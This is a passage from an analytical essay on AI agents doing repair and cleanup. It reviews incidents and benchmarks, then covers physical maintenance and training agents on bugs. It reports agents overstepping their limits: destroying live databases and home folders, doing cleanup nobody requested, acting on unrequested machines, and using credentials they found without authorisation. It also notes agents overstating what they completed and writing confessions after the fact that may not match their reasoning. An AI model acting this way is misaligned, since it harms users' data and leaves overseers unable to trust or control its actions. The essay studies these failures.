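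Claude began deleting the duplicates directly through AWS. Meanwhile, Grigorev copied the old Terraform folder to the new computer so that Claude could compare the two sets of resources. Claude unpacked the folder and replaced the current state file with the old one, which Grigorev didn't notice. When deleting the duplicates through AWS ran into difficulty, Claude switched to a Terraform command that destroys everything listed in the state file. Grigorev thought this sounded logical, since Terraform had created the duplicates, and let it run. The command would have targeted the duplicates if Claude hadn't replaced the state file. Instead, it destroyed the course platform, including a database with two and a half years of students' homework and projects.

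The automatic backups disappeared too. AWS's support staff found a copy that Grigorev couldn't see and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. One table had 1,943,200 rows. Nobody seems to dispute this account, and Grigorev writes that the incident "was my fault" for relying too much on the agent and on untested backups. Fortune (2026) traced the loss to the setup mistake on the new computer, which created the duplicates, but by Grigorev's account the live platform was lost only after Claude replaced the state file.

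By then the agent had diagnosed the problem correctly, and the remaining work was cleanup. The incident is a clear example of an unknown prior state, because Claude and Grigorev both misjudged what the command would affect. It also shows how hard it can be to check whether a command worked as intended. This one finished normally, and Grigorev believed it had removed only the duplicates until he found the course platform down.

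### Cleaning up the wrong things

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on July 9, 2026, and within days several users reported that its largest version, Sol, had deleted their files. The investor Matt Shumer had asked Sol to do a cleanup task in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671*, one of Codex's helper agents got the location of a folder wrong and ran a command to delete Shumer's whole home folder. Shumer stopped the command, but it had already deleted almost all the files on the computer.

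Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team, explained the mistake in a statement quoted by Willison (2026). The model tried to point $HOME, the setting programs use to find a user's home folder, at a temporary folder. It then deleted the real home folder instead, which Sottiaux called "an honest mistake". A cleanup command that names $HOME will delete the real home folder if the setting hasn't changed, so the model could have avoided the loss by checking the setting's value before deleting anything.

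Sottiaux wrote that OpenAI had looked into "a handful of reports" and that the problem was most common when users had turned on full access and turned off both the sandbox, which limits the files a command can reach, and an automatic review of risky commands. *The Agentic Blast Radius* (Vaughan, 2026) finds that every reported deletion happened with full access and no sandbox. Techzine's *OpenAI explains why GPT-5.6 Sol deletes files* reports that Sottiaux considers the behavior undesirable even when someone has deliberately switched the protections off. In August, according to Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026), OpenAI changed Codex so that it checks the target of a deletion command before running it.

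The $HOME explanation fits Shumer's case, but it doesn't obviously fit that of the developer Bruno Lemos, who lost a live database a few days later. Lemos had asked the model for a small set of test data so he could try out an application on his own computer. According to *危！GPT-5.6会自动删文件，AI初创老板痛失整台Mac* (鹭羽, 2026), the model produced the data, tested the whole application and then started cleaning up data without being asked, which wiped the live database. Vaughan blames the tests, which the model also ran without being asked. Lemos had made a backup by hand an hour earlier, so the loss was limited.

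Lemos asked for construction, while Shumer asked for cleanup. If the model mistook the live database for a test one, Lemos's case illustrates the problem of an unknown prior state. Shumer's case fits the premises badly because the model had no fault to find and made a command error that an agent could just as easily make during construction. It illustrates only the risk of harm, and only loosely, because it involved a personal computer rather than an online service with customers.

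OpenAI had already seen a similar mistake inside the company. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a report on the model's testing, describes a user who allowed Sol to delete three remote virtual machines (computers simulated in software), numbered 1, 2 and 3. Sol looked for them in one namespace, a named group of resources, and didn't find them. It then chose machines 5, 6 and 7 without asking, stopped the programs running on them and forcibly removed working copies of code. It stopped after the user objected, and acknowledged that unsaved changes on machine 6 might be lost.

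This task was also cleanup, but the agent needed to work out why the machines were missing. They could have been in another namespace or already deleted, or the user could have mistyped their names. None of these explanations would justify removing work from machines 5, 6 and 7. The case illustrates two difficulties of repair, the unknown prior state and the risk of harm. Unlike the incidents that users publicized, this one comes from the model's developer, OpenAI, which had no commercial reason to exaggerate it. However, the description is a summary from OpenAI's monitoring system rather than a full record.

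OpenAI attributes such behavior to eagerness to finish the task and a tendency to treat an action as allowed unless someone has clearly forbidden it. The same report describes a case closer to repair, in which a remote job couldn't read its files and the user had asked Sol to keep the work running. Sol searched hidden folders for stored credentials, copied them to the remote machine and restarted the job, although the user had not authorized this. OpenAI reports no damage, but the agent at PocketOS had searched for a token in much the same way.

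Similar reports have continued, and not only about OpenAI's models. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* describes a case in which a clash between variables again played a part. In November 2026 a Codex user, lasertiger, complained in *Told to reboot a server, it destroyed systemd, destroyed containers* of more than $10,000 in costs after asking for a restart. If accurate, this is a case of simple maintenance gone wrong, but the report is unconfirmed.

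### How the cases fit the four premises

The table classifies each case by what the agent was doing when it caused the damage, which often differs from what the user first asked for.

| Case | Work at the time | Premises illustrated | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Construction | Unknown state, harm, hard-to-check success | Lemkin recovered the data manually |
| Kiro | Repair, if the employees are right | Harm, perhaps unknown state | Service returned after 13 hours |
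| DataTalks.Club | Cleanup | Unknown state, harm, hard-to-check success | AWS restored the database |
| PocketOS | Repair | Unknown state, harm | Railway restored the data |
| GPT-5.6, Shumer | Cleanup | Harm, loosely | No recovery reported |
| GPT-5.6, Lemos | Cleanup, on one account | Harm, probably unknown state | Lemos had an hour-old backup |
| GPT-5.6, wrong machines | Cleanup | Unknown state, harm | Some work possibly lost |

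Only two of the seven cases were repairs, and four were cleanups. Cleanup falls between construction and repair. It is often the last step of building something, and there may be no fault to find, but the agent has to know exactly which things are safe to remove. An agent in Do and colleagues' tests made a smaller mistake of the same kind when it deleted a library's source file. These cases support two of the premises, the unknown prior state and the risk of harm, but they also show that both can apply outside repair.

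### What the agents' confessions are worth

The agents at Replit and PocketOS both wrote dramatic admissions of guilt. Crane treats the PocketOS admission as important evidence because the agent listed the rules it had broken, including one against running destructive commands unless a user asks for them. The list shows that the rules were available to the agent when it wrote the admission, but not what led it to delete the volume.

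A language model writes such an explanation after the event, usually in answer to a question that implies it did something wrong. It can build a plausible story from the record of its commands, as an outsider could. An agent would naturally write "I guessed instead of checking" whether it had guessed, misread the volume's name or never considered the live environment. The claim that the PocketOS agent believed its command would affect only the test environment is based on this admission, so it deserves less confidence than the record of the request. Replit's agent gave its explanation in the same exchange in which it was wrong about the rollback.

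Even the reasoning that a model writes before it answers can misrepresent what influenced it. In one OpenAI test, a patient suggests a diagnosis before the model gives its own. GPT-5.5 often mentioned the suggestion in its reasoning but presented its conclusion as if it came independently from the clinical evidence. Still, OpenAI found that monitoring programs detect misbehavior much better when they can read this reasoning than when they see only the model's actions and final output. A full record from before the deletion would therefore be better evidence than a confession, though it would not completely explain what happened.

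### The limits of incident evidence

Nobody has published a count of the times agents repaired things safely, so even a complete list of disasters would not be enough to calculate a failure rate. Failures also get more publicity than successes. Shumer's post about the deleted files had 4.5 million views, according to an article collected by the AI Incident Database, whereas a user whose cleanup went well has little reason to post about it. OpenAI says the absolute rate of severe misbehavior is low, though higher for GPT-5.6 Sol than for GPT-5.5.

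Comparing kinds of work has the same problem, because the share of agents' work that is cleanup is unknown. If it is a tenth, four cleanup cases and three from everything else would make cleanup about 12 times as risky per task. If it is half, the ratio falls to 1.3. Even a known share would not make the ratio reliable, because there are only seven cases and they were chosen largely because they became famous.

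Incident databases can make the evidence look more independent than it is. The entry on Shumer lists four reports, but all are July 2026 articles that repeat the same posts and statements. The OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) also relies on news coverage, and AI wrote part of its text. Together, the two entries still provide only the users' accounts and OpenAI's reply.

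Press reports can also overstate AI's role. In March 2026 the Financial Times suggested that AI-written code had caused several outages on Amazon's shopping site. In a further statement, Amazon said that only one of the incidents had involved AI tools, that AI had not caused it, and that the newspaper had corrected some of its claims. But Amazon sells Kiro, an AI coding tool, so it has an interest in playing down AI's role. Last Week in AWS's *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* treats the company's two rebuttals, issued three weeks apart, as a sign that it was coping rather than informing.

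Broad permissions are a stronger alternative explanation. Replit's agent could reach live data during development, Kiro had a misconfigured role, Grigorev let Claude run Terraform without reviewing each step, and Shumer had given Codex wide access. Tighter limits might have prevented most of the damage even if the agents were no better at judging risks. Amazon is also right that a person with the same access could make the same mistake, and there are no figures on whether people do so less often.

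In both the PocketOS incident and OpenAI's credentials case, the agent's own behavior helped determine how much access it had. The PocketOS agent met an obstacle, searched for a way around it and used a token it found, which nobody had given it for that purpose. OpenAI's case followed the same pattern. A company therefore can't know the risk just by listing the permissions it meant to give.

None of the seven cases shows an agent working through many possible faults and settling on the wrong one, as agents did repeatedly in SREGym. This may be another effect of which incidents get publicized, because a wrong diagnosis often just leaves a service broken for longer, and to customers that looks like any other long outage.

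## Maintaining physical equipment

In most of those incidents, somebody eventually found a copy of the data the agent had deleted. A machine has no equivalent of a backup, so if a technician snaps a corroded bolt, nobody can restore it to its earlier condition.

Suppose the web shop's checkout had failed because the database server overheated when the chiller that cools its room stopped. An agent could restore service by moving the database to another site, but somebody would still have to repair the chiller.

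### A chiller is not a program

Every copy of a software release is identical, but two chillers of the same model may have little in common after ten years. One may have a worn bearing and the other a pipe half blocked with scale, so a vibration that is normal for one is a warning sign in the other. Parts can also fail gradually, and in ways that no wiring diagram shows, such as leaking or working loose. However, a chiller's design rarely changes after delivery, whereas engineers may change a web shop several times a day. The chiller's manufacturer can also list the common ways each part fails. The set of possible faults is still open-ended, but it may grow more slowly than that of a busy online service.

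The prior state of physical equipment is usually harder to discover than that of software. A programmer can make a program record almost any value by adding a line of code, but a sensor costs money, takes up space and can itself break. Reading a file leaves it unchanged, but to see a chiller's bearing, a technician may have to drain the chiller and take it apart, which can damage a seal that was sound.

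Agents also seldom have a copy of the equipment to experiment on. A company with one chiller can't try a risky repair on a duplicate first, and many repair steps can't be undone. Testing a repair is slow too, because a badly seated seal may hold for weeks before it fails.

Factory assembly avoids most of these problems. A robot on a production line receives new parts of known dimensions in known positions and repeats the same movements thousands of times. If a part doesn't fit, the factory can discard it. A robot sent to remove an installed part ten years later might find it rusted in place, painted over or replaced by a different model.

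### Maintenance that causes faults

During the Second World War, a team of scientists under C. H. Waddington studied why so many of Britain's Coastal Command aircraft were out of service. According to STLE's *Sometimes less is better*, the team plotted unscheduled repairs against flying time and found that repairs rose sharply after each routine service, carried out every 50 flying hours, then declined until the next one. In *The Waddington Effect*, Ignizio replots the figures and finds that repairs settled at about six per ten flying hours just as the next service was due.

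Waddington concluded that maintenance was "doing positive harm by disturbing a relatively satisfactory state of affairs". If the services had been preventing breakdowns from wear, the breakdown rate should have been climbing again by 40 to 50 hours, but it wasn't. Crews may look harder for defects on the first flights after a service, which could explain some of the peak but not the lack of a rise at the end.

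The team recommended longer intervals between services, better staffing and clearer instructions. Reliability Academy's *Is doing more maintenance ‘good’?* credits these changes with increasing the effective size of the fleet by over 60 percent. The account comes from a training company and doesn't separate the benefit of doing less maintenance from the benefit of doing it better.

A recent study found a similar pattern in light aircraft. AIN (2026), an aviation news outlet, reports that researchers examined accidents and serious incidents from 2008 through 2024 and compared those caused by the aircraft alone with those caused by human error alone. In the first hour after an inspection, the risk of an aircraft-caused event was 33.8 percent above the baseline set by the human-error events. AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, reports that the excess fell to 27.5 percent in the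 third hour and disappeared after 31 hours, and that the risk reached a minimum of 43.6 percent below the baseline at 188 hours before it began to rise.

These figures don't show that owners should skip inspections. An inspection can prevent an accident that would have happened 200 hours later, and the eventual rise suggests that some inspections do this. If pilots fly more carefully just after an inspection, they will also have fewer human-caused accidents, which would make the aircraft look worse by comparison. And aircraft that reach 188 hours without an inspection can't be on a 100-hour schedule, so the later figures describe a different group. Waddington's explanation still predicts the early excess.

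F. Stanley Nowlan and Howard Heap reached a related conclusion from airline records in 1978. They studied parts and systems at United Airlines and asked how likely an item was to fail in the next interval, given that it had survived to a certain age. ReliaMag's *The Six Failure Patterns* explains that the resulting curves had six shapes, and Accendo Reliability's *How To Manage Each Failure Pattern With An Effective Maintenance Strategy* gives the share of each:

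| Pattern | Chance of failure as the item ages | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Bathtub curve | High at first, then low, then rising | 4 |
| Wear-out | Steady, then rising | 2 |
| Fatigue | Rising gradually | 5 |
| Initial break-in | Low at first, then steady | 7 |
| Random | Steady throughout | 14 |
| Infant mortality | High at first, then lower and steady | 68 |

The last three rows add up to 89 percent, so most items had no age at which they began to wear out. According to WBDG, a guide to building design, Nowlan and Heap concluded that only setting a maximum operating age would have little or no effect on the failure rate, whatever the limit. For the 72 percent of items in the first and last rows, replacing a sound old unit puts a new one at the point on the curve where failure is most likely. *How Systems Fail* applies this to repaired units too.

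This is compatible with the idea that wear makes every machine different, because a complex item contains many parts that wear at different rates, and its failures can be spread so evenly over time that its age predicts almost nothing. The airline may also have replaced some items too early for wear to show. A human or AI technician therefore learns little about a machine's condition from its age and has to examine it, which Waddington found could do harm. The shares are of types of item in one airline's fleet, so they may not apply to chillers.

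### Livingstone on Deep Space One

Spacecraft are an extreme case of equipment that nobody can reach. *A Model-based Approach to Reactive Self-Configuring Systems* (Williams and Nayak, 1996) describes Livingstone, a program by NASA researchers that would diagnose faults on board and choose how to recover from them. The paper explains that there were far too many possible failures for engineers to write a response to each before launch, so they gave the program a model of the spacecraft and let it work out the responses.

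Each component has its own small model. The electronic driver that controls a valve, for example, can be on, off, failed in a way that a reset will cure, or permanently failed. The model describes how the component behaves in each mode. A driver passes the command "open" to its valve when it is on and passes nothing when it is off. The model also lists how the component can change modes, either in response to a command or through a failure. Livingstone combines the components by linking the output of one to the input of the next.

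After each command, Livingstone compares the sensor readings with its model's predictions. If they disagree, it uses Bayes' rule to find the most likely set of changes that would explain the readings.

Suppose the accelerometer shows no thrust, and that either an engine failure or an accelerometer failure would certainly produce this reading. If, for example, the engine has a 0.1 percent chance of failing and the accelerometer has a 0.2 percent chance, the accelerometer is twice as likely to be at fault. But if a temperature sensor also shows that the engine is overheating, which a broken accelerometer wouldn't explain, the engine becomes the more likely cause. Williams and Nayak acknowledge that the calculation is hard when a fault makes a reading neither certain nor impossible.

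Like the method for finding minimal sets of faulty parts, Livingstone uses each contradiction to rule out many combinations at once. Williams and Nayak tested it on a simulated spacecraft with 80 components averaging 3.5 modes each, which allows up to about 3 × 10⁴³ combinations. In seven failure scenarios, it examined between 4 and 16 candidates and took 1.5 to 5.5 seconds. Each time it kept two or three candidates instead of narrowing them to one, which Williams and Nayak attribute to the small number of sensors. Designers limit sensors because they add weight.

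Livingstone then searches for the commands with the lowest penalty that will achieve the current goal in a single step. For example, the Cassini spacecraft's main engine system has two engines, and its fuel lines have latch valves, which can open and close repeatedly, and pyro valves, which an explosive charge can switch only once. If the left engine overheats and stops producing thrust, the ideal recovery is to fire the two pyro valves leading to the right engine and open the remaining latch valves. Firing any other pyro valves would needlessly use up options. Livingstone avoids this because its designers can assign a high penalty to irreversible actions. It doesn't calculate the value of keeping an option open, since it looks only one step ahead.

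In May 1999 Livingstone flew on Deep Space One as part of Remote Agent, a system that also included a planner and a program to carry out its plans. JPL, the NASA laboratory that ran the mission, says in *Computer Program Assumes Spacecraft Command* that Remote Agent would first try a quick remedy, such as turning a camera off and on, then make a new plan, and finally wait for help from Earth.

JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* (1999) reports that Remote Agent handled all four failures the team simulated. When the camera seemed to be stuck on, Remote Agent made a new plan that allowed for the extra power use. It reactivated an electronics unit that had stopped responding. When a sensor failed, it correctly traced the fault to the sensor rather than the device being measured. When a thruster wouldn't open, the software switched to a way of steering that didn't need that thruster,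 Rayman writes in *Dr. Marc Rayman's Mission Log*. In a real failure of this kind, the thruster would have stayed broken. Livingstone's recovery was mitigation, and it worked only because the spacecraft's designers had provided another way to steer.

Two real software problems also occurred. On the second day, Remote Agent failed to turn off the ion engine. *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, 1999) traced this to a race condition in Remote Agent's code that left two parts of the program each waiting for the other. JPL says Remote Agent supplied a list of possible reasons, but engineers identified the defect. Later that week, supporting software failed to confirm that the ion engine had changed state. Remote Agent rightly stopped the startup, but the situation was outside the experiment's scope. The agent's record of the spacecraft's state no longer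 matched the real one, though the mismatch turned out to be harmless.

So Livingstone succeeded on failures that people had chosen for it but was less useful on failures that nobody had planned. In separate tests on circuits, each component had an "unknown" mode, which partly compensated for gaps in the models by letting Livingstone identify a part as faulty without knowing how it had failed. This mode doesn't help when the fault is in something the model omits.

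The mission also shows the limits of having a copy. Unlike the owner of a single chiller, the team had several ground versions of the spacecraft's computer, some connected to spare flight hardware. They ran the program about 3,000 times on Earth without seeing the race condition. On the first day in space, the planner reached its plan in an unfamiliar way, and engineers later found that a file of asteroid targets differed between the spacecraft and the ground version.

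The engineers wrote a patch for the race condition, but managers decided not to send it because it hadn't been tested enough. They judged the defect unlikely to recur in a shorter experiment and prepared a fallback in case it did. The team had treated earlier bugs similarly. As launch approached, a review board rejected 18 of 66 proposed code changes, including six of the last ten, because each might disturb a system that had already passed its tests. Waddington had given the same reason for leaving aircraft alone.

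### How language models do as maintenance advisers

Language models bring general knowledge that Livingstone lacked, and nobody has to write a model of each component for them. IBM's *AssetOpsBench* (Patel, Zhou et al., 2025) is the best-known test of how well they use that knowledge. It has 141 tasks about four chillers and two air handlers that cool data centers. The agent can consult 2.3 million sensor readings, 53 descriptions of how parts fail, and 4,200 maintenance records covering 11 years. In one task, a user asks for next week's energy consumption for Chiller 9. The agent should answer that it can't forecast this, because the chiller used no power in the preceding days and was evidently switched off.

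GPT-4.1 did best, completing 65 percent of the tasks when it could call on specialized helper agents one step at a time and 38 percent when it had to plan all its steps in advance. Llama 4 Maverick improved from 59 to 66 percent when helper agents could ask the main agent for clarification. A search of 881 recorded runs found 122 cases in which an agent overstated what it had completed.

Most of these tasks involve retrieving and combining records, so the score is a fairly weak measure of diagnostic ability. *Knowledge Graphs as the Missing Data Layer for LLM-Based Industrial Asset Operations* (2026) reports that the benchmark has grown to 467 tasks and that the best published score is still about 65 percent, again from GPT-4.1, which dates from April 2025. It finds that failures are most common in counting across documents, combining sources and following connections between pieces of equipment.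 Patel and colleagues also tried 15 tasks about compressor faults on a metro train, and agents completed only four (26.7 percent). The results were nearly perfect on 42 tasks from a system already in commercial use.

*Can LLM Agents Efficiently Identify Appliance Faults?* (McCabe, Lukens and Huang, 2026) provides a cleaner test of diagnosis, using a simulated espresso machine. The machine has one of nine faults, such as a failed heating element or a leaking valve, and the agent sees readings from eight sensors. The agent has ten turns and names a fault on each. If it is wrong, it can refill the tank, remove scale or run one of two tests, and then read one sensor again.

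Of twelve models, Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the fault on the first guess most often, 61.1 percent of the time. The three open models managed 13 to 15 percent, barely better than picking one of nine faults at random. The better models did well when given more turns. Claude Sonnet 4.5 needed an average of 1.74 turns to find the fault and the newer Claude Sonnet 5 needed 2.26, compared with five for a program that guesses at random without repeating itself.

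Faults that change the boiler's temperature were easy, taking two turns or fewer on average. Scale in the pipes took more than four, because the agent has to reason that scale increases resistance, which reduces the flow and leaves less coffee in the cup. The open models often ran out of turns. With nine faults and ten turns, this should happen only if an agent repeats its wrong guesses. Listing the guesses already made reduced these failures to under 8 percent of attempts.

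Diagnosis is easier in the simulation than in a real kitchen because the list of faults is complete, the agent learns immediately whether its guess is right, and the score is based on the number of turns taken rather than damage done. The 61 percent result therefore looks modest, although the test didn't include the strongest models of late 2026.

*When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools* (Kim, 2026) tested recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on 150 runs of a simulated chemical plant with six possible conditions. Seven models averaged 64.67 percent when given a summary of the plant's readings. A simple statistical classifier trained on other runs of the same plant scored 83.33 percent. When the models received the classifier's answer along with the readings, they improved to 77.43 percent, still worse than the classifier alone.

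Most of the difference came from the models not accepting the classifier's correct answers. When a model was wrong by itself and the classifier was right, it kept a wrong answer in 140 of 295 cases. When the model was right and the classifier was wrong, it switched to the classifier's answer in only 15 of 99 cases. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have scored 92.76 percent. However, the classifier needed labeled examples of every condition, which a simulator can produce in any number but a real plant can't.

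Even after a correct diagnosis, someone has to decide what to do. *DiagnosticIQ* (De Silva, Patel and colleagues, 2026) turns 118 rules written by maintenance experts into 6,690 multiple-choice questions. Each describes a machine and the readings that triggered an alert, and most ask which action fits. Claude Opus 4.6 led 29 models with 73.6 percent, but its score fell to 59.8 percent when there were ten options instead of four. Nine engineering practitioners averaged 45 percent on a small sample.

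A program that merely picked the option worded most like the question scored 52.7 percent, which makes beating the practitioners less impressive. De Silva and colleagues also reversed the conditions in the questions, so that "above 80 degrees" became "below 80 degrees", and added the option "none of the above", which was now the correct answer. Claude Opus 4.6 still chose the originally correct action 63 percent of the time. A technician who followed that advice might open a valve to fix a problem the machine didn't have.

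### From advice to repair

In all four of these tests, the agent produces text, and a person would have to do the physical work. This helps because the technician can smell burning insulation, notice a wet pipe, and refuse to follow bad advice.

In November 2026, something in a room full of boxes was beeping too infrequently to find by ear (Willison, 2026). Willison had Claude Code build Beep Locator, a program that triangulates a beep using several devices placed around the room. The agent constructed an instrument to supply readings that nobody had, but a person still had to open the boxes.

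A robot doing the repair would have to find the right bolt, reach it, and sense whether it was turning or about to break. None of the four benchmarks measures this, so a high score on them would not show that a robot could maintain a chiller. Remote Agent did not need to handle parts because it could do everything by switching equipment that was already connected. Robots in orbit have also avoided repairing old hardware. In 2020 a Northrop Grumman spacecraft docked with Intelsat 901, a communications satellite running low on fuel, and steered it for the next five years without changing the satellite's own hardware.

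Designers can make physical repair much easier by building machines from modules. A data center technician usually replaces a server's faulty power supply instead of mending it. The new module has known dimensions and goes into a known position, so installing it is close to factory assembly, and a robot could plausibly do it. Like restarting a program, swapping a module can work without anyone learning exactly what was wrong.

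A technician still has to choose which module to replace. Suppose one of three circuit boards is faulty, each is equally likely to be the one, and the technician replaces them one at a time until the machine works. On average the technician removes two boards, one of them sound, so the workshop will find nothing wrong with half the boards it receives. Maintenance engineers call this result "no fault found". If the technician replaces all three at once to save time, the share rises to two thirds.

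A high rate of such results doesn't necessarily mean the work was bad. If each swap takes ten minutes and finding the faulty board takes two hours of testing, swapping is better whenever spare boards are cheap and handling them does no harm. Waddington's figures suggest that handling often does. If every swap had a 2 percent chance of bending a connector or disturbing a cable, two swaps would carry about a 4 percent risk. Nowlan and Heap's figures add the risk that the new board will fail early.

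Modules also don't help when the fault lies between them or outside the machine. A power surge that destroyed one board can destroy its replacement. A corroded connector may work again simply because the technician pulled one board out and pushed another in, and the original board will then pass every test in the workshop. A board with an intermittent fault will also pass if the fault doesn't appear during the test. The workshop will then shelve it as a good spare, and another technician will install it in another broken machine.

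## Training agents to find faults

An apprentice technician learns to diagnose partly by watching someone suspect a circuit board, test it, find that it works, and move on to another. Language models learn mostly from written records, which usually leave out the tests of boards that turned out to be fine.

### What repositories leave out

Public code repositories hold finished programs and the history of changes to them, so someone learning to build software can study a feature's description, code and tests together. For a bug, the repository usually has the report and the final patch, but seldom the explanations that the programmer considered and rejected, or the checks that ruled them out. Even less is public about outages, because the logs and performance figures describe companies' private systems. If models get better at whatever they were trained on most, they should be better at writing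 code than at finding faults.

Nobody outside the AI companies can inspect the leading models' training data, so the evidence for this argument is indirect. Some of the best comes from *BugPilot* (Sonwane, White and colleagues, 2025), which trained copies of a small model, Qwen3-32B, on records of larger models successfully fixing bugs. Before this training, Qwen3-32B solved 25.0 percent of SWE-bench Verified. Training on Claude Sonnet 4's runs raised that to 49.9 percent, while training on GPT-5's raised it only to 31.4 percent, even though GPT-5 fixed more of the bugs. Claude wrote remarks alongside its actions more than 30 times in an average run, and GPT-5 did so less than once. The small model therefore learned much less from records of a good debugger's actions when they left out the reasons. The two sets of runs may have differed in other ways, though, and records of building software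 might show the same effect.

*OpsLLM* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.2 answered 84.5 percent of the questions in an outside test of operations knowledge but diagnosed only 21.6 percent of the incidents in an outside set. Knowing a lot about operations evidently didn't make the model good at diagnosis. But the diagnosis test is also stricter, since an answer counts only if both the component and the type of fault exactly match the official wording.

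The training data for OpsLLM, a model meant for both jobs, shows how scarce worked diagnoses are. Documentation, websites, forums and existing datasets supplied 14,431 examples. Only 596 examples showed a diagnosis based on a system's own data, and the researchers had to make those by injecting faults and having another model write out the reasoning.

What's missing is investigations rather than repairs. Sonwane and colleagues mention one collection of 110,000 bugs taken from GitHub issues.

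### Making bugs to practice on

Researchers can create practice problems for agents by breaking working programs. Because they know what they broke, they can automatically check whether an agent has fixed it.

*SWE-smith* (2025) describes a way to create bugs for agents to practice on at a large scale. The method starts with a Python project whose tests pass. It then alters the code by fixed rules, has a model rewrite single functions, or has a model undo an earlier improvement. Any change that makes a test fail becomes a practice bug. Model-written changes alone produced 267 bugs from the web framework Flask, with very little human work.

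Sonwane and colleagues thought such bugs were too narrow, because many were simple logic errors and the fixes were short and usually in one file. Their own pipeline, BugPilot, collects bugs that an agent introduces by accident. The agent, running Claude Sonnet 4, tries to add a feature it has invented to one of 128 projects without breaking anything. If an existing test then fails, the researchers keep the broken version as a bug, and a model writes a bug report from the test's output. Claude then tries to fix the bug, and the researchers train the smaller model on its successful runs. Claude fixed 41.4 percent of these accidental bugs, compared with 65.9 percent of SWE-smith's.

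The first round of training used bugs from SWE-smith and from R2E-Gym, a collection made by reversing real changes to Python projects. The researchers then compared several additions:

| Training given to Qwen3-32B | SWE-bench Verified (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 25.0 |
| First round: 5,621 successful runs | 49.9 |
| First round, then 1,200 runs on deliberately planted bugs | 49.9 |
| First round, then 1,200 runs on more SWE-smith bugs | 50.5 |
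| First round, then 1,200 runs on accidental bugs | 51.9 |
| First round, then reinforcement learning on accidental bugs | 52.4 |
| About 9,000 runs from all three main sources | 54.6 |

Practice more than doubled the model's score, but most of that gain came from the first round. The model scored 1.4 points higher after training on accidental bugs than after training on the same number of extra SWE-smith bugs, a difference of about seven problems out of 500. It was also imitating a stronger model, which scored 66.9 percent with the same tools, so practice alone might not have taught it as much.

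SWE-bench Verified also gives the agent a written report of each bug, so a higher score is weak evidence of better diagnosis. Results on 40 problems that involve several files may be better evidence. The untrained model succeeded in 1 of 120 attempts and the best trained model in 2 of 120, even though the accidental bugs had typically come from changes to about four files.

The reinforcement learning in the table doesn't use a teacher's runs. The model attempts each bug eight times, and the training method compares each attempt's reward with the group's average, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains. If all eight attempts fail, or all succeed, their rewards are the same and the model learns nothing from them. A model that fixes a bug 40 percent of the time will have both successes and failures in about 98 percent of groups (1 − 0.4⁸ − 0.6⁸). If it fixes the bug 1 percent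 of the time, only about 8 percent of groups will be mixed. Practice bugs therefore have to be hard enough that the model sometimes fails, but easy enough that it sometimes succeeds.

Self-play is one way to keep training tasks suitably difficult as the model improves. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025), a single model both plants bugs and fixes them. When a repair attempt fails, the partly repaired program is used as a new, harder bug. The researchers found that this worked better than practicing only on bugs from earlier rounds of self-play. Self-play also addresses Sonwane and colleagues' worry about their own method, that a sufficiently good model may stop introducing bugs when it adds a feature.

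But the bugs still reflect what a model has learned about how bugs look. When simply told to plant bugs, the self-play model ended up making superficial one-line changes. *SWE-at-Scale* (2026) tries to avoid this by training the model that plants bugs on real fixes from projects' histories.

### Practicing on outages

Training an agent to find faults in live operations requires a running system that can be broken on purpose. For OpsLLM, the researchers used Online Boutique, a demonstration web shop made of many small services. Their program picked a service at random and overloaded its processor, exhausted its memory, or slowed or dropped its network messages for two to five minutes. It recorded the type, place and time of the fault as the correct answer. Another program then searched the logs, performance figures and request records for anything unusual and reduced about 60 megabytes of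 data to a 20-kilobyte summary.

The model read that summary, along with a list of possible components and fault types, and wrote its reasoning and a diagnosis. Training began with the 15,027 written examples and continued with reinforcement learning on 1,538 injected faults. The next table compares the largest version with its starting model and three general models.

| Model | New faults from the same injector (%) | Outside benchmark (%) |
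|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, before training | 8.7 | 6.0 |
| OpsLLM-32B | 79.0 | 32.3 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 11.7 | 27.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 10.3 | 21.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 10.0 | 19.2 |

OpsLLM beat the best of these general models by 67 points on faults from the injector it had trained with, but by only five on the outside benchmark. Much of what it learned must have been specific to one shop, a few kinds of fault and the researchers' way of labeling them. The general models' scores support this inference, since all three did better on the outside benchmark than on the injector's cases. Some of the training did carry over to the outside benchmark, where OpsLLM scored more than five times as high as its starting model. In a smaller test on a ticket-booking system, the 14-billion-parameter version diagnosed 32 percent of 50 cases, 10 points more than its own starting model.

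OpsLLM also never practiced choosing what to check, because a program had already gathered the evidence. Datadog's Scout 1.0, released in October 2026, did practice this. According to Sugue, Datadog started with a general model, GLM-5.3 Flash, and built simulated investigations from past incidents and data recorded around real alerts. Scout had to query that data with tools like those in Datadog's product, test competing explanations and support its conclusion. These incidents had known causes and happened without anyone injecting a fault, so they should be more realistic than Online Boutique's. But recorded data can't show what would have happened if the agent had rolled back a release.

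Datadog claims that Scout, at a medium compute setting, matches GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 at high settings on the company's target tasks, at an estimated three to eight times lower cost. It also says Scout beat the larger GLM-5.3 on SREGym at less than a quarter of the cost. Sugue reports cost ratios but no accuracy figures for these vendor claims. Even if they are correct, Scout's advantage over the leading general models is its lower price, which matters because a cheaper model can investigate more alerts. EconoTimes' *Datadog Expands Bits AI, Adds AI Control Plane as Shares Rise 3.22%* (2026) reports that Datadog has since built Scout into its incident-response product, Bits AI.

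*Teaching a 9B model to investigate production alerts* shows the same trade-off between accuracy and cost. Datadog trained a model with 9 billion parameters to work out which recent change caused an alert. Measured by how often the right change was among its top five suggestions, the model reached 87 percent of GLM-5.3's score at about 5 percent of the cost.

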